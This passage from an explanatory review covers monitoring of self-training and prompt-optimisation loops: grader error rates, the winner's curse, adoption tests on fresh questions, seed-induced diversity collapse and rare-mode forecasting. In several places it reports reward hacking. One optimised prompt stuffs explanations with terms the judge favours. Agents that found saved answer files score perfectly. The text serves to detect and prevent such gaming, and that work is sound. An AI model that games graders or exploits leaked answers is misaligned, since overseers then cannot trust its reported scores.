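Reading the wrong outputs that the grader accepted can reveal a problem sooner. In the same example, the dangerous mistake appears in only 1% of the first model's answers, but it makes up about 5% of accepted answers because the grader rejects every other kind of mistake. A reviewer who checks 100 accepted answers will probably find about five wrong ones, all with the same fault. In 100 unfiltered answers, that fault would appear about once, among 79 ordinary mistakes.

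The FPR becomes harder to measure as the model improves. After one round of this loop, about 5% of answers are wrong, so finding 200 wrong ones takes nearly 4,000 labels. Tracking the share of accepted answers that are wrong is more practical at that stage. With 200 labels per round, the developer could see that share rise from about 6% after the first round to nearly 14% after the tenth.

### When the score rises and quality does not

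Wahi reports a clear case of a model's score rising while its work did not improve. A language model judge compared a contract reviewer's explanations with those of human reviewers and passed those that gave the same reasoning. The loop rewrote the reviewer's prompt so that every explanation began with a stock passage full of terms the judge favored. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewer's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change.

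This is a field report on edited prompts, with one run per result. No single test suite it lists is the right size to produce both percentages, so the two rates probably cover different sets of cases. That makes the exact size of the jump uncertain, but the change in wording and the unchanged precision are enough to show what went wrong.

A judge can also look more accurate than it is if its developer checks it on the same examples used to tune it. Wahi's code judge matched the reference scores exactly for 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but for only 51.9% of all 54. If its results on the 15 stayed the same, it matched 41% of the other 39. Some of that gap may come from the labels, because people scored the 15 and another model scored the rest.

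Rewriting the judge's scoring instructions four times did not improve its agreement. Asking the judge for its reasons before the score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9% of the 54 directories, a gain of five. The change takes little effort to try, but a gain this small is weak evidence that it works in general.

Faults in the surrounding software can raise scores too. One rewrite of the judge's prompt replaced all the instructions with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the software filled in 3 out of 5 for every reply. These scores happened to be closer to the human scores than the judge's real ratings were, so the loop selected the broken prompt as its best. Counting missing and unreadable verdicts each round would reveal such a fault.

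To catch leaked answers, Wahi recommends adding a test case that a system can pass only if it has seen the answers. The idea came from a case that accidentally required a reviewer to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Agents that had found saved answer files passed it and scored 47 out of 47, while the same system without file access scored 68.1%. In a self-training loop, such cases have to stay out of the training data, or the model may learn the wrong answers.

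### Luck in choosing the best version

Even an accurate test gives misleading results if a developer keeps choosing whichever version scores highest on it, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose four models each have a true accuracy of 50%, and each answers its own 16 random questions. The best score will be too high by about 13 percentage points on average. With 256 questions each, the error falls to about 3 points.

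Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each of up to 20 rounds, the model proposed four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version. The loop scored versions on the same test questions every round, while Hu and Tang used a separate set of 600 questions to measure true accuracy.

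With 16 reused questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the true accuracy. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. When the task was sorting bank customers' queries, the measured score of the small-set loops rose by 12.5 points, but their true accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Hu and Tang fixed the study's design in advance, with eight runs per setting.

The larger question set sometimes led to better choices as well as more accurate scores. The smaller model's true gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points on a question-classification task, but did not clearly rise on school maths problems.

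Stricter rules for accepting a new version did not help. Choosing a version on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half led to a final score 1.6 points lower than keeping the best-scoring version, a difference that could be chance. Requiring a conventional significance test reduced the gain on question classification by 7 to 12 points, because with so few questions most real improvements failed the test.

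A small audit set gives a less biased measure of progress. Hu and Tang scored the first and current versions of the model on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points because the set was so small. If two models get different results on a share q of n questions, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is roughly √(q/n). For models that differ on a fifth of the questions, that is 5.6 points with 64 questions and 2 points with 500.

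The study involved editing prompts and programs, without retraining any weights. The same selection effect should appear when a developer chooses between retrained models, but its size will depend on the number of models and how much they differ.

### Testing each update before adopting it

Most self-training loops carry every updated model into the next round. In *Selection Is Not Learning*, Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested whether those updates are worth keeping. They studied three methods in which a model trains on tasks generated within the loop. These methods choose tasks that look neither too easy nor too hard, but apparent difficulty is a weak predictor of what the model will learn from a task. Even when the tasks had verified answers, 60 of 96 updates did not make correct answers more probable.

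Their remedy is to freeze the updated model, compare it with the current one on fresh questions, and adopt it only if it does better. Otherwise the loop keeps the current model. They tried this on 64 updates from each method:

| | Without a test | With a test |
|---|---|---|
| Updates adopted | All | 23–52% |
| Harmful share of adopted updates | 47–77% | 13–16% |

The test kept 78% to 87% of the useful updates. Adopting the same number of updates at random left the share of harmful updates as high as before, so the improvement did not come from adopting fewer updates.

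Fresh questions matter because an update that won on one set of questions may have won by luck. If m questions are used, the chance that a worthless update appears better by more than β is at most

exp(−mβ²/2)

when each answer is simply right or wrong. With 600 questions and a margin of 10 points, this limit is 5%. If the same questions had already served to pick the best of four updates, the limit would be 20%. In the experiments, any positive margin was enough for adoption, so this guarantee did not apply.

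Yang and colleagues also ran a longer, ten-round loop that combined the test with other changes. Average maths accuracy for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model was 31.8% with the test and 29.8% without it, over three runs each.

This does not contradict Hu and Tang. Their simplest loop already rejected versions that scored worse, and their stricter rules relied on a small, reused set of questions. Yang and colleagues compared testing on fresh questions with no testing at all.

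The adoption test used answers that models had agreed on, so it could miss mistakes the models share. Trusted labels would avoid this. The test questions also need to cover abilities outside the training task, because self-training may damage those abilities while the main score rises.

### Random seeds that the model learns

The software that generates training data can itself destroy the data's diversity. Developers often fix its random seed, the number that determines all its random choices, so they can repeat a run exactly. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that fixing the seed can be disastrous in a self-training loop.

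They used vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. For each possible next token, vLLM draws a random number x that averages 1, divides the token's probability by it, and picks the token with the highest result. A token with probability p wins with probability

exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

Averaged over all values of x, a token's chance of winning equals its probability p, as it should. But if a token with a probability of 5% draws x = 0.01, it wins 83% of the time. When a whole batch shares one seed, every prompt gets the same draws, so the same token appears at the same position in many unrelated texts. Retraining on those texts makes that token more probable. If the next round reuses the seed, the token gets the same low draw and wins even more often.

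Liu and Han trained each model on 2,100 of its own texts per round. The table shows the share of four-word sequences that were distinct after three rounds. All the runs started at 0.98 or above.

| Random seed | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all prompts, same every round | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Shared by all prompts, new every round | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| Separate for each prompt, same every round | 0.998 | 0.999 |
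| Separate for each prompt, new every round | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The rapid loss occurred only when prompts shared a seed and that seed was reused across rounds. With a new shared seed each round, some phrases still spread, but more slowly. By the eighth round, one phrase had reached 15% of texts in one of three longer runs and 30% in another. Giving every prompt its own seed prevented the problem. Most settings had only one run, but seven models from five families showed the same difference between a reused shared seed and separate seeds.

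Changing the seeds afterwards does not fully repair the model. When Liu and Han gave the damaged StableLM-2 model separate seeds, 46% of its texts still contained the phrase that had taken over. Checking for repeated openings before training is better. In five of the models, 6% to 9% of the first texts began with the same three words as another text when the seed was shared, compared with at most 0.3% when the seeds were separate.

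The fault also affects published work. Kazdan and colleagues compared replacing data with accumulating it, and the code for their language-model experiments used one seeded setting for batches of identical prompts. In one round of the released data, three quarters of the rows were texts that appeared 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han did not test how much the repetition changed the results.

Counting distinct phrases is not enough to monitor text quality. With separate seeds, three other models still became incoherent within three rounds, even though nearly all their word sequences remained distinct. Perplexity under a separate language model revealed the change.

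### How long to train in each round

With more training per round, a model learns more of its new data, including the errors. Sanders, Henter and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, tested how much training per round is too much. They trained a speech generator on a few recordings labelled for emotion or for which words the speaker stressed. The model then gave each remaining recording the label that best helped it reproduce that recording, trained further on all the data, and labelled the recordings again.

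The experiments used 3, 10 or 50 passes through the data per round. With 50 passes, labelling accuracy fell in both tasks. In one test with stress labels for 1% of the data, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped from about 0.45 to 0.24. Ten passes gave the most reliable results, though three sometimes did better in later rounds. A likely reason for the drop at 50 passes is that networks tend to learn simple patterns first and memorise wrong labels later.

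Sanders and colleagues measured labelling accuracy on separate recordings after each round and kept the labels from the most accurate round. They then trained a new model from scratch on those labels, so that it did not inherit damage from earlier rounds. Listeners preferred the new model to one trained on labels from a single pass in three of four comparisons, and the fourth was a tie. The loop did not help when 20% of the data already had labels.

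This loop labelled real recordings and did not train on generated speech. It supports testing several training lengths, but ten passes may be far too many for a language model learning from its own text.

### Forecasting the loss of rare outputs

Before running the full loop, a developer may want to know whether a rare kind of output will survive it. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) splits this forecast into two parts.

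One part is the luck of sampling, which needs no experiment. If 5% of outputs are of the rare kind, a training set of 128 should contain about six, but there is an 11% chance that it contains three or fewer. The other part is how the model responds to a given number of rare examples, which they measured by training many models for one round each. Combining the two gives a table P of the chances of moving from one count to another in a single round. The risk after G rounds is then

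starting probabilities × P × P × ... × P × h

with P appearing G times. Here h is the chance, for each final count, that the new model produces less than half the original share of rare outputs.

In tests on ten kinds of small model that generated points on a plane, six-round forecasts of risk were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine kinds. The error was 16.4 points for the tenth, because its response to the data kept changing from round to round. A short trial run can reveal this problem. The forecasting method also used short trial runs at six settings to supply realistic starting models, so it reduces the number of full loops but does not eliminate them.

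Counting a whole category can also hide a loss within it. In a loop that generated pictures of clothing, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

The loops in this study mixed real and generated data without a grader. With a grader, the calculation would also have to include how often the grader accepts rare outputs, and a small error in that rate would compound every round.

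### A monitoring procedure

Before the first round, the developer gives every prompt its own seed, checks whether unrelated outputs share their opening words, and sets aside an audit set that will play no part in selection. Each round then has four steps:

1. Label a few hundred new outputs, both accepted and rejected. Estimate TPR, FPR and J, and sort the accepted mistakes by kind.
2. Compare the grader's average score with the share of outputs that the trusted labels mark as good.
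3. Measure diversity and coherence separately, for example with pass@k or distinct phrases and with perplexity under another model.
4. Compare the updated model with the current one on fresh questions, and adopt it only if it does better.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises but trusted accuracy does not | The model exploits the grader's errors | Stop and correct the grader, or use a correct one more often |
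| J is within two standard errors of zero | An uninformative grader or too few labels | Label more outputs before training again |
| One kind of mistake dominates the accepted errors | A systematic grader error | Add a check for that mistake |
| Unrelated outputs share phrases | A shared random seed | Use separate seeds and return to an earlier model |
| Accuracy on fresh questions falls as a round's training continues | Too much training per round | Train for fewer passes |
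| Rare outputs disappear | Sampling noise or selection | Enlarge the sample or add real data |

The loop should stop when two updates in a row fail the test on fresh questions, and the developer should keep the last model that passed. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the test rejected 13% to 22% of useful updates. If those rejections were independent, the test would reject two useful updates in a row only 2% to 5% of the time. The loop should also stop if J is still indistinguishable from zero after more labelling. The audit set then provides the final estimate of progress and its standard error.

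Experiments with retrained models directly support testing updates on fresh questions and using separate seeds. The evidence for the audit set comes from edited prompts, and the evidence for shorter training comes from labelling speech. Arithmetic and experiments in which error rates changed during training support measuring J again each round. The two-failure rule is a rule of thumb, and none of these studies tested the whole procedure.
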